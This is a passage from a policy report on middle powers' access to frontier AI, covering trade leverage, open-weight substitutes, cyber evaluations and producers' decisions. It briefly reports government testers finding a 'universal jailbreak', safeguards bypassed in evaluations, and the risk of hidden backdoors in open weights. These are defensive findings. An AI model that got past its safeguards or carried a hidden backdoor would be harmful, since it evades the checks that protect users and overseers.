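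More recent deals are broader and vaguer. In November 2025 South Korea promised the United States that its laws on digital services would not subject American companies to discrimination or "unnecessary barriers". A Korean official who wanted to raise that $20,000 fine would have to expect a complaint from Washington. Under an agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia has to consult the United States before making a digital trade agreement with another country that would jeopardise essential American interests. A clause like this would give Washington an early say in any coalition Malaysia wanted to join. The deal's future has been uncertain since February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind it.

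US threats can change another country's policy even without a trade agreement. Canada cancelled its tax on large digital companies in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August, Trump threatened to impose new tariffs and restrict exports of American chips to countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. A country that relies on those chips has to consider whether it could lose some of its supply by passing a new AI law. If twenty countries passed the same law at once, punishing them all would be more expensive for the US, but so far the US government has negotiated with most of its partners one at a time.

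### Forums open to smaller states

Canada and Japan can form coalitions because other countries want them as members, but many states belong to no such group. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 118 countries that took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Only the G7 countries took part in all seven. The figure of 118 is still widely used, but it predates Pax Silica, WAICO and the New Delhi summit, and a count that included them would probably be lower.

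The UN includes all of these countries. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI every year. At the Dialogue, governments and others discuss how to govern AI. The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. When the assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

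Nepal's vote counted as much as that of the United States, which is rare in AI governance. Nepal also gets an expert assessment that it could not afford to produce and that no company or producing country controls. However, the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and the Dialogue cannot bind anyone. Nepal can use them to put a problem on the agenda or find allies, but no developer has to change anything as a result.

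As host of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, India could set the agenda, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi chose to emphasise fair access, climate resilience and inclusive growth over the dangers of frontier models. Froman writes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* that the immediate risk for countries like India is that a few rich nations capture the benefits. Around 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration. A small state could sign it, present its own projects and meet the heads of the leading AI companies, but could not hold them to anything. Just before the summit, Leicht argued in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that the best international AI policy was to fix national strategies.

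Britain hopes for a firmer agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office. The compact would commit countries to keeping humans in control of AI, disclosing risks and incidents, allowing independent checks and using AI for public benefit. Both producing countries belong to the G20, so the compact could reach the governments whose decisions matter most. Most small states are not members, so Ghana would have to work through the African Union, which has a seat, and Nepal would need an invitation or a chance to sign later. If the compact required incident reports to be shared with every signatory, even a signatory that had no part in drafting it would have a right to receive them.

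Some doubt that such forums will produce binding rules. Chatham House argues that rivalry between the United States and China, weak institutions and private companies' control of information make an effective global system unlikely until a crisis makes inaction worse than agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* advises against waiting for such a system. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI is binding, but Schwab and colleagues found that it creates no duties aimed specifically at general-purpose models. A forum may still be useful before a crisis if governments use it to agree on whom to call and what information to share.

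### Does regulation waste bargaining power?

Leicht (2026), in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, objects to using importing countries' laws to influence how frontier models are built, a criticism he aims mainly at AI safety campaigners. In his view, these countries have little leverage over the United States and should use it for their own interests. He argues that a law making a developer test its model for dangerous abilities benefits the whole world, but the country that passed it faces the quarrel with Washington and is no more certain to get the next model.

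He also expects such laws to fail when they matter. He accepts that the EU's code of practice is an effective way to implement the parts of the Act on general-purpose models. But he thinks that if a requirement became a real burden, the developer would ask the US administration for help and the EU would give way. The EU's data protection law spread in the 2010s partly because few politicians were paying attention, and he doubts that an AI law can spread the same way now that AI is a leading political issue. He is also unsure that the Act reveals much more about frontier models than California's SB 53 already does. A later section examines whether the EU's rules have changed what developers do.

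Leicht would rather these countries defend themselves against criminals who misuse AI, limit the damage to jobs and incomes, and adopt the technology well. He and Dean Ball argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that the contest in which middle powers can lead is adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

Part of this criticism applies to few countries. Schwab and colleagues reply that the jurisdictions they studied have already made the change Leicht recommends, since most of those jurisdictions' rules concern how banks, courts, platforms and public bodies use AI. India doesn't need leverage over the United States to require an Indian bank to test its lending model before using it. A country that wants to adopt AI widely will need many such rules anyway. The actual disagreement is about the duties the EU places on developers and any law that copies them.

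The best defence of those duties is that a law can create leverage as well as use it up. Froman, a former US trade representative, warns that American companies may struggle to export AI to a world with a hundred different sets of rules, each of which might need its own compliance staff and version of the product. Importing countries could offer these companies a single set of tests and reports in return for early access, notice before a withdrawal, or continued service to hospitals. A country with no rules of its own has nothing to offer in such a deal. But the EU, India and Japan would first have to agree on the rules, and their existing laws have little in common.

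The offer would also be worth less while computing power is scarce and developers have other customers waiting. Even a successful deal would bind only the companies unless the US government signed it too. Leicht is therefore right that regulation does not secure access by itself. But he tends to discount one benefit of the duties on developers, which is that European officials can demand documents and test a model themselves. SB 53 gives them no such right, and Congress could override the law without consulting Europe.

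## How well open and cheaper models replace the frontier

The four strategies differ first in how well they assume substitutes can replace frontier models. If a hospital that loses Fable can draft its discharge letters just as well with a free open-weight model, the cut-off is an inconvenience, and its government would be foolish to make concessions on energy, data or policy to prevent another. If the free model is much worse, large concessions may be worth making. Measurements so far suggest that substitutes do well enough for office work and much coding, but are much worse for advanced science and cyber defence.

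### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and his two Carnegie colleagues base their advice to middle powers on how fast the best models improve and how much better those models are than open or cheap ones, which they call the "frontier premium". Combining these two variables gives four scenarios. In the table, the strategy for Chokepoint World is Carnegie's, and the other three are inferred from the two variables.

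| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Strategy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Hold a position in the supply chain that makes the US reluctant to cut the country off |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate a place among the partners that get the best models |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganise companies and public services around AI quickly |
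| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Adopt widely, and compete on how well local firms use AI |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. Developers learn to block distillation, and the US keeps its lead in chips partly by enforcing its export controls, so Chinese models fall further behind. American security agencies then push to limit who gets models whose cyber and military abilities far exceed those of Mythos.

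The two variables tend to move together. If progress comes mainly from more computing power, the country with the most of it improves fastest and pulls further ahead. The world may also shift from one scenario to another, so Winter-Levy and his colleagues advise governments to hedge and keep their options open. They add that waiting for certainty can leave a country worse off, as Taiwan would be today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

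A single premium is a simplification, however, because the gap between frontier models and open or cheaper ones varies by use. A country can face a small gap in its tax offices and a large one in its cyber agency at the same time.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and later published the weights, according to TechInformed. A week after the launch, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released a joint assessment of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (CAISI 2026). Fear of AI-enabled cyberattacks was a reason for the June export order, so this ability is a useful one on which to compare Kimi K3 with frontier models.

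The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had been the strongest open-weight model in June and scored 24 per cent. The most capable models achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

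In the second test, models attempt a 32-step route through a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole route in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

CAISI calls the results preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way through, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-run bank.

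The evaluators also switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. A bank in Madrid that buys the public version also gets the safeguards, which may block much of the work its security team wants done. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the evaluators. The scores therefore show what a country loses if it is left off the list for a model like Mythos 5, but they probably overstate what it loses if a model like Fable becomes unavailable.

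### How many months behind

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models by release date. On 70 short cyber tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In internal tests, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

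yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, sets out how to calculate such a lag:

lag = D − T

An open model's lag is the time between the first date on which any closed model scored at least as high and the open model's release. On a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that score. Fable 5 scored 60, so a customer who had to replace it with GLM-5.2 that month would have dropped nine points. The lag does not measure how much worse the work would have been.

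Epoch AI's general index illustrates the same problem. Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about eight points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

| Ability | Lag of open models | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| General | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
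| General, DeepSeek V4 only | About 8 months | CAISI, spring 2026 |
| Cyber | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

The evidence that open models are closing the gap with the frontier is weaker than often claimed. Epoch AI's page of estimates, *Open-weight models*, puts the general lag at about three months in October 2025, slightly shorter than the figure for 2026. In cyber, AISI found that the lag had shrunk, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the top of AISI's range. The safest reading is that open models have stayed between a few months and most of a year behind.

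A lag calculated on the open model's release day also understates how far behind its users are. Suppose the lag is four months, a ministry takes two months to test and install the model, and it then uses the model for three months until the next version is ready. Over those three months, the ministry goes from six to nine months behind the frontier.

The Austrian institute oiip calls this catching up a "rubber-band dynamic" and considers it the great equaliser "for now". It thinks countries can get "strategically sufficient" AI without building a frontier model. This optimistic case for a small premium depends on open developers continuing to catch up. AISI is more cautious, warning that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

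### Where the gap matters

In October 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger version of Kimi K3. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training by trial and error, across hundreds of kinds of task. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, up from 44 for Kimi K3. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58, while Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. The October index appears to be harder than the June one, because Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, scored 60 on the June index.

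An average score hides large differences between tasks. The table uses results that Franzen (2026) collected in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

| Kind of work | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (rating) | 1,846 | 1,866 | Artificial Analysis |
| Tasks in business software | 73% | 70% | Artificial Analysis |
| Analysis of financial documents | 64.4 | 62.2 | Moonshot |
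| Coding at the command line | 65.7% | 66.4% | Moonshot |
| Very hard exam questions | 52% | 61% | Artificial Analysis |
| Research-level physics | 25% | 32% | Artificial Analysis |
| Scientific computing | 38.1 | 63.3 | Moonshot |

The rating for professional tasks works like a chess rating, so a 20-point lead means Opus 5.5 would win about 53 of every 100 comparisons, a difference few offices would notice. In scientific computing, Opus solves about five problems for every three Kimi does. Moonshot combined its own test results with other people's published scores, and the test conditions differed. Small differences in its rows therefore mean little, but a gap of 25 points is too large for the conditions to explain.

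ORF Middle East argued in May that Chinese open models were already sufficient for most business work, and that buyers choose on price once a model is good enough. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and the newer GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

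Benchmark scores may overstate how well open models can replace closed ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes closed models as more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores, and predicts that the difference will matter most to people who bring a model new problems all day. A lawyer may therefore notice it even when a claims department, which does the same job thousands of times, does not. Buyers' behaviour gives a rough check. Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so companies that are free to choose either and still pay for Opus presumably get something that the scores don't measure.

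Security differs from tasks such as writing discharge letters, where a model only has to be good enough, because a defender's tools have to keep up with the attacker's. Leicht argues that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries accepts an unacceptable security deficit. Open models already give attackers substantial help. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A country can reduce that danger without anyone's permission by installing updates faster.

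Developers may also deliberately keep open models weaker at cyber tasks. Moonshot cut hacking data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes this as a deliberate reduction in the model's ability to write working exploits. The model still scored 64 per cent on Artificial Analysis' cyber index, up from 41 per cent for Kimi K3, so the cut did not make it harmless. But if developers routinely hold back such skills, foreign defenders cannot count on open models to catch up in them.

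### What it takes to run one

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few organisations own a machine that can run it. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes of fast memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding the parameters alone would take 35 H100s, or about ten of Nvidia's newest chips. The model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which reduces computation but saves little memory, because the next token may need any of them.

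The system also needs memory for the text it is processing, up to a million tokens per request, and it has to serve many people at once. This helps explain why Moonshot advises running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked processors.

At the prices and power use that Woodward and Rogoyski collected for very large clusters, 64 processors would cost about $2 million to $3 million and draw roughly 80 to 115 kilowatts. A small site would pay more per processor, and a hospital service would want a second set in case the first failed. Even so, the total is a small part of the budget for domestic inference described earlier, and many middle-income countries could afford it, though they may find it harder to hire engineers who can keep the system running.

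Capacity is a tighter limit than price. Suppose 60 hospitals each write 150 discharge letters a day, and each letter uses 10,000 tokens of reading and writing. Together they need 90 million tokens a day. A single attempt at the simulated network could use up to 100 million. If the cyber agency or a few hundred programmers moved their agents onto a fallback sized for these letters during a cut-off, they would overwhelm it.

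Smaller countries can use smaller models instead of frontier ones. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier models from at most a year earlier. A clinic in Nepal could run one on a desktop computer and might not need a larger model for translation or summaries.

The licence also needs checking, because Moonshot publishes its models under its own terms instead of a standard open-source licence. The terms for Kimi K3 let other companies host it, so a country without a suitable data centre could rent the model from a local or regional firm. This would protect the country from a decision by Moonshot, though not from one by the hosting company.

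### Whether new open models will keep coming

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are a more capable hedge than people commonly assume, but also a more politically exposed one. A published model cannot be recalled, so the political risk is mainly to access to the next one.

Washington could discourage the use of Chinese open models by stopping American cloud companies from hosting them or by refusing chips to data centres that run them. Either would be easier to enforce than a demand that foreigners delete their copies, which was not mentioned in July's reports that Washington was considering restrictions. ORF Middle East expects countries that adopt Chinese models on a large scale to face the kind of American scrutiny that buyers of Huawei's network equipment did. A Vietnamese software firm with American customers might then drop Kimi even if Vietnamese law allowed its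 use.

Part of the concern about Chinese models is technical. ORF Middle East points out that open weights do not reveal the data or rewards used to train a model, so a hidden backdoor could survive inspection. Running the model on an isolated network prevents it from sending data abroad, but does not show whether its answers are sound.

Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from releasing open models. In April it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from Beijing to Singapore, which shows that it is willing to keep Chinese-developed AI out of foreign hands. So far it has had good reasons to allow the releases. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping's call in Shanghai in July for "a symphony of international cooperation" on AI, which came with promises to Africa, Latin America and Southeast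 Asia. Free models make that offer believable. Beijing could change its mind once a Chinese model matches Mythos, because releasing it would give the same abilities to China's adversaries.

The most likely cause of a slowdown is commercial, since it requires no government decision. Interconnects predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will run short of money as early as late 2026, and that the effect on their models will be visible three to nine months later. Alibaba built its reputation on open releases, but Epoch AI's data already list its Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. American developers could also cut off one source of progress by blocking distillation of their models, as in Chokepoint World.

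If Chinese releases of open models stopped, a country relying on a stored model four to seven months behind the frontier would be 16 to 19 months behind a year later. The wider gap might hardly affect its hospitals, but it would affect its cyber agency. Open models from elsewhere, such as Mistral Large 4 from France and Amazon's Ergo from the United States, reduce the dependence on China. Future versions of Ergo would still be subject to American export law, so Mistral is the supplier least exposed to decisions made by the United States or China.

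### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The April jump in cyber ability can be used to test whether open models still trail by four to seven months. If they do, one of them should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. CAISI and AISI could rerun ExploitBench on every major open release, using the downloaded weights instead of the developer's hosted version, and record when one first achieves the most serious outcome on 20 of the 41 tasks. If one does so by early 2027, that would suggest the premium stays small even after a breakthrough. If none does until 2028, countries would have good reason to pay heavily for frontier access in this field.

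For ordinary work, governments need trials with their own staff more than another benchmark. Doctors could grade letters drafted by an open model and a frontier model without knowing which model wrote each one, and record the errors and the time spent correcting them. The trial should include unusual cases, because closed models are said to handle those better.

Such a trial would help the ministry estimate how much more the frontier model is worth. Suppose the two models made equally few serious errors, but the frontier model saved doctors an extra 30 seconds per letter. Over the 9,000 daily letters in the earlier example, that would save 75 hours of doctors' time a day, worth about €1.6 million a year at €60 an hour. The ministry should therefore accept no more than that in extra fees or concessions to use the frontier model for its letters.

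## Whether importing countries have changed what producers decide

Importing countries have changed some of what American AI developers do, such as how they protect models against misuse and which features they sell in a particular market. They have had much less effect on the US and Chinese governments. No importing country has had a vote on any of those governments' main AI decisions since 2025, or a remedy against them.

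Importing countries that join a partnership, or sell cheap electricity in return for access, expect the producing country to consider their wishes, while those that pay for a fallback expect it to ignore them eventually. Influence is hard to prove because a government that changes course usually has several reasons and seldom says publicly which mattered most. It helps to look at who benefited first and what the producer asked for in return.

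### The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's rule would have capped chip imports for most of the world from May 2025. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day it came out, because it left 17 EU members outside the top tier. They argued that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland's government protested too. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of it was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule.

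The best evidence for allied influence is the Commerce Department's announcement of the repeal. The department said it was repealing the rule because the rule would have burdened American companies and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The Europeans had already made the second objection.

But the administration had several other reasons. Nvidia attacked the rule in January, and Microsoft asked the new administration in February to remove the limits on middle-tier countries. President Trump had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office. He was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, promoting technology deals that the caps would have obstructed. Reuters had also reported in April that officials were considering replacing the tiers with agreements negotiated country by country, which would let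 them use chips as leverage in trade talks. A government that mainly wanted to please its allies is unlikely to have chosen that replacement.

The objections probably made the repeal easier to justify, but they had not stopped the previous administration from issuing the rule. Importing countries had the middle degree of standing, since anyone, including foreign governments, could comment on the rule for 120 days, but officials could ignore the comments. The repeal did not raise that standing. Poland escaped the caps, while the Gulf states later negotiated deals whose terms are partly secret.

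### The return of access in June and July 2026

The June export order followed a failed attempt to get Anthropic to pause the release of its new models, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Allies then objected in public and in private. The EU had spent weeks negotiating with Anthropic for Mythos and lost the model days after getting an offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at their summit in France.

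The controls ended after about two and a half weeks, but the sequence of events suggests that allies were not the main reason. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5. The European Commission had signed the Pax Silica Declaration the day before, but this did not get the EU access. Axios reported that on 1 July, after the controls had ended, a Commission spokesman was still looking forward to more talks with Anthropic about Mythos. Lutnick's published conditions concerned Anthropic's security measures and gave no allied government a role.

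The administration had strong reasons at home to relent. American cybersecurity experts had complained, and Anthropic had improved Fable's safeguards. If officials had wanted only a pause while the company fixed the problem, they had already got one.

They also had a commercial reason to end the controls. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) argues that the order undermined the administration's own programme to export American AI. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, warns that each unpredictable pause pushes foreign users towards Chinese models. If such worries helped to end the controls, foreign customers mattered more than allied governments.

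Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents on American surveillance and foreign customers began looking for alternatives to American technology. Kerry pushed the White House to consider the commercial damage as well as national security. In 2014, the White House gave foreigners additional safeguards against surveillance.

Europe later won more than that, because it could block data transfers that American companies needed. The EU's Court of Justice twice struck down the arrangement that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States. In 2022, after the second ruling, President Biden created a court that can hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance and order corrections. This is a real remedy, although it took nine years. The EU has no similar leverage over an export order, since refusing to buy American models would mostly hurt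 its own hospitals and companies.

When the order went out in June, importing countries lacked even the lowest degree of standing, because nobody had to inform them. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios afterwards that it was important to include trusted partners in the process. The EU sent a delegation to Washington to plan a regular dialogue covering frontier models. The dialogue could lead to consultation on later decisions, but the Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw access.

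### Requests around the NATO summit

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. European allies wanted Mythos for cyber defence, and at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected that the official programme would barely mention the subject.

The Ankara summit did not bring about the wider access that Anthropic was then arranging, because the company had announced it before the June order. Nor did the summit secure access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, which went only to American organisations in September.

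Allies may have had more influence on Anthropic than on the US government. Project Glasswing was at first open only to Americans, and Kerry heard foreign diplomats complain about this. Anthropic opened it to other countries after weeks of talks with the EU. Anthropic also had its own reasons, since foreign banks run much of the same software as American ones and are potential customers.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes developers as deciding access case by case. An ally can therefore argue for access directly to a developer, which amounts to consultation. But the US government can overrule the developer, as it did in June.

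### Britain's AI Security Institute

The clearest evidence that an importing country can change a frontier model comes from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how British and American government testers found a "universal jailbreak", a way past a model's safeguards that works on many kinds of request. Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability. OpenAI said the same month that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Some of those reports led to engineering fixes or further training of its filters.

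Both companies have an interest in praising a government they work with, and their own staff might have found the flaws eventually. Still, a company fixing a specific flaw after a government reported it is better evidence of that government's influence than a policy change some weeks after a protest.

The institute influences how models behave but not who may use them. It lost access to Fable in June along with everyone else, and in September the White House interrupted the institute's early testing of new models before reversing course in October. Testing resumed, and the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

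It is unclear why the White House changed its mind. New Statesman (2026) credits the institute with helping to set the agenda for AI safety testing worldwide, so American officials and developers may have wanted its expertise. But the magazine also discusses *Europe 2031*, a scenario in which Britain gets better access than most of Europe because it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. If the alliance was the deciding factor in October, Japan could not get the same treatment by building an equally good institute. In either case, Britain's role is advisory, and although developers listen to its testers, the testers cannot stop a release or insist on seeing the next model.

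### How developers have responded to the EU's rules

The EU's AI Office can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market, but there is little evidence so far that the AI Act has changed how American companies build their models. Most of them signed the code of practice, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own frameworks for handling dangerous abilities before the Act became law, so they were already doing much of what the code calls for. California now requires such frameworks too. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, too recently to judge their effect fairly.

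Other rules have had more visible effects. While Italy's data protection authority was blocking ChatGPT in April 2023, OpenAI let users everywhere switch off their chat history. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Within days, X, the social network that hosts Grok, stopped the chatbot from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothing. Regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations by then, so the two Asian governments were not the only source of pressure.

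In both episodes the regulator could close a market and asked for a change that cost the company little. A demand to train a model differently would cost much more to meet, and a company could not legally meet a demand to keep supplying a model against an American order. Developers can also respond to a rule by selling less. In 2024 Meta withheld its models that handle images from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The EU had changed a producer's decision, but the change left European companies with fewer models to choose from.

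Voluntary commitments made at summits have also had some effect. At the AI summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just as that summit was due. Importing countries had helped to set this deadline, although the companies chose what the frameworks contained and the US government supported the commitments.

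### Who was in the room in autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026 six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The commitments are voluntary, but the White House has since set deadlines for them. The companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Importing countries took no part. A hospital in Spain may benefit from a better-audited model, but the Spanish government has no say in what the auditors check.

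Six weeks later, importing countries wrote their own text with developers. Nine governments, including Canada, France, Japan and Sierra Leone, signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) with nine companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control. They also promise to support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which requires little beyond what they already do.

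Neither producing country signed the declaration, nor did Google or Meta. It sets no deadlines for developers and does not promise supply or notice before a withdrawal. If the companies that signed keep their word, importing countries will be better informed about the models they buy. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts, and they have good reason to prioritize the one with deadlines, which comes from a government that can restrict their exports.

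In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. In November the two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control. According to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

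No importing country took part in either meeting. Some may have influenced the talks beforehand, since the Netherlands and South Korea hosted international conferences on military AI in 2023 and 2024 where human control was a main theme. But the United States and China have their own reasons to fear a war started by machine error, and they had already agreed in 2024 to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. An incident channel between them also leaves out the countries where many incidents will happen. If criminals used a Chinese model to attack a bank in Jakarta, Indonesia would depend on the United States or China to share what they knew.

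The United States convened the signing of the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November and appears to have led the drafting. Three days earlier, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that Washington wanted to turn the alliance into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, to possible limits on their freedom to regulate, and to the term "superintelligence". The Trump administration has called all AI "Super Intelligence" since September, but most people take the term to mean a machine far more capable than humans.

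European governments were therefore consulted, since they saw the plan in advance and could comment on it, but they probably did not change much. The State Department's account of the final declaration, as Times of Oman reports it, still refers to "Super Intelligence" supply chains and still covers everything from ports to digital platforms. The EU did not sign at first, but a day later the Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within the week, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report. If they signed the same text, their objections delayed their signing but did not change the declaration.

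Nothing published so far gives members a vote in the declaration's working groups. The groups were an American idea from early on. Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute in January that the coalition would form groups around each partner's expertise. A member whose experts know more than US officials about lithography, for example, could be persuasive in such a group. The declaration also creates no common list of controlled technology, so the Dutch government still decides what ASML may export and the US government still decides who gets Mythos.

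### Structural brokerage

Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics is more optimistic about countries between the two powers. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran argues that trusted auditors gain influence because AI is hard to inspect. Regulators can check procedures even when they cannot explain a model's answers, much as they approve a medicine after clinical trials without knowing exactly how it works.

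Tran argues that a country with technical skill and close ties to both the United States and China can gain influence by using the two powers' uncertainty about each other's AI, a process Tran calls "structural brokerage". Such "technological swing states" cannot impose rules on either power, but each power has a reason to keep them from moving closer to the other.

Tran describes three ways of doing this, with an example of each. South Korea delays a final choice between China and the United States and negotiates exceptions, because more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024 while it depends on the United States for security. Singapore aligns selectively, working with different powers on different subjects and offering its own AI governance framework as a template. India mediates between competing ideas of what AI rules are for. Tran credits it with using its 2023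 G20 presidency to give development and inclusion more weight.

If the theory is right, a producing country should treat these three better than their loyalty alone would explain, or make concessions for fear of losing them.

| Decision | What happened to the three countries | Fit with the theory |
|---|---|---|
| US controls on chipmaking equipment for China, from 2022 | South Korean companies got exemptions for their Chinese factories | Good |
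| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | South Korea was in the top tier; India and Singapore were not | Poor |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | India chose the themes, and both powers endorsed the text | Good, but only for wording |
| Export order, June 2026 | All three lost both models with everyone else | Poor |
| US–China talks, autumn 2026 | The two powers dealt with each other directly | Poor |

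The South Korean exemptions are the strongest evidence for the theory. They let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese factories without a separate licence each time. In August 2025 the Commerce Department revoked the open-ended exemptions, effective at the end of the year, but it then approved shipments for 2026. South Korea gained time but now has to request approval every year. Washington may also have feared that crippling those factories would help Chinese memory makers, but that fear arises from South Korea's position between the two powers, as Tran would expect.

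Alliance with the United States explains which countries the Diffusion Rule placed in its top tier better than brokerage does. Tran presents South Korea's place there as part of its hedging, but Denmark and New Zealand were in the same tier without acting as brokers. The rule also capped imports by India and Singapore, which fit the brokerage theory at least as well as South Korea does.

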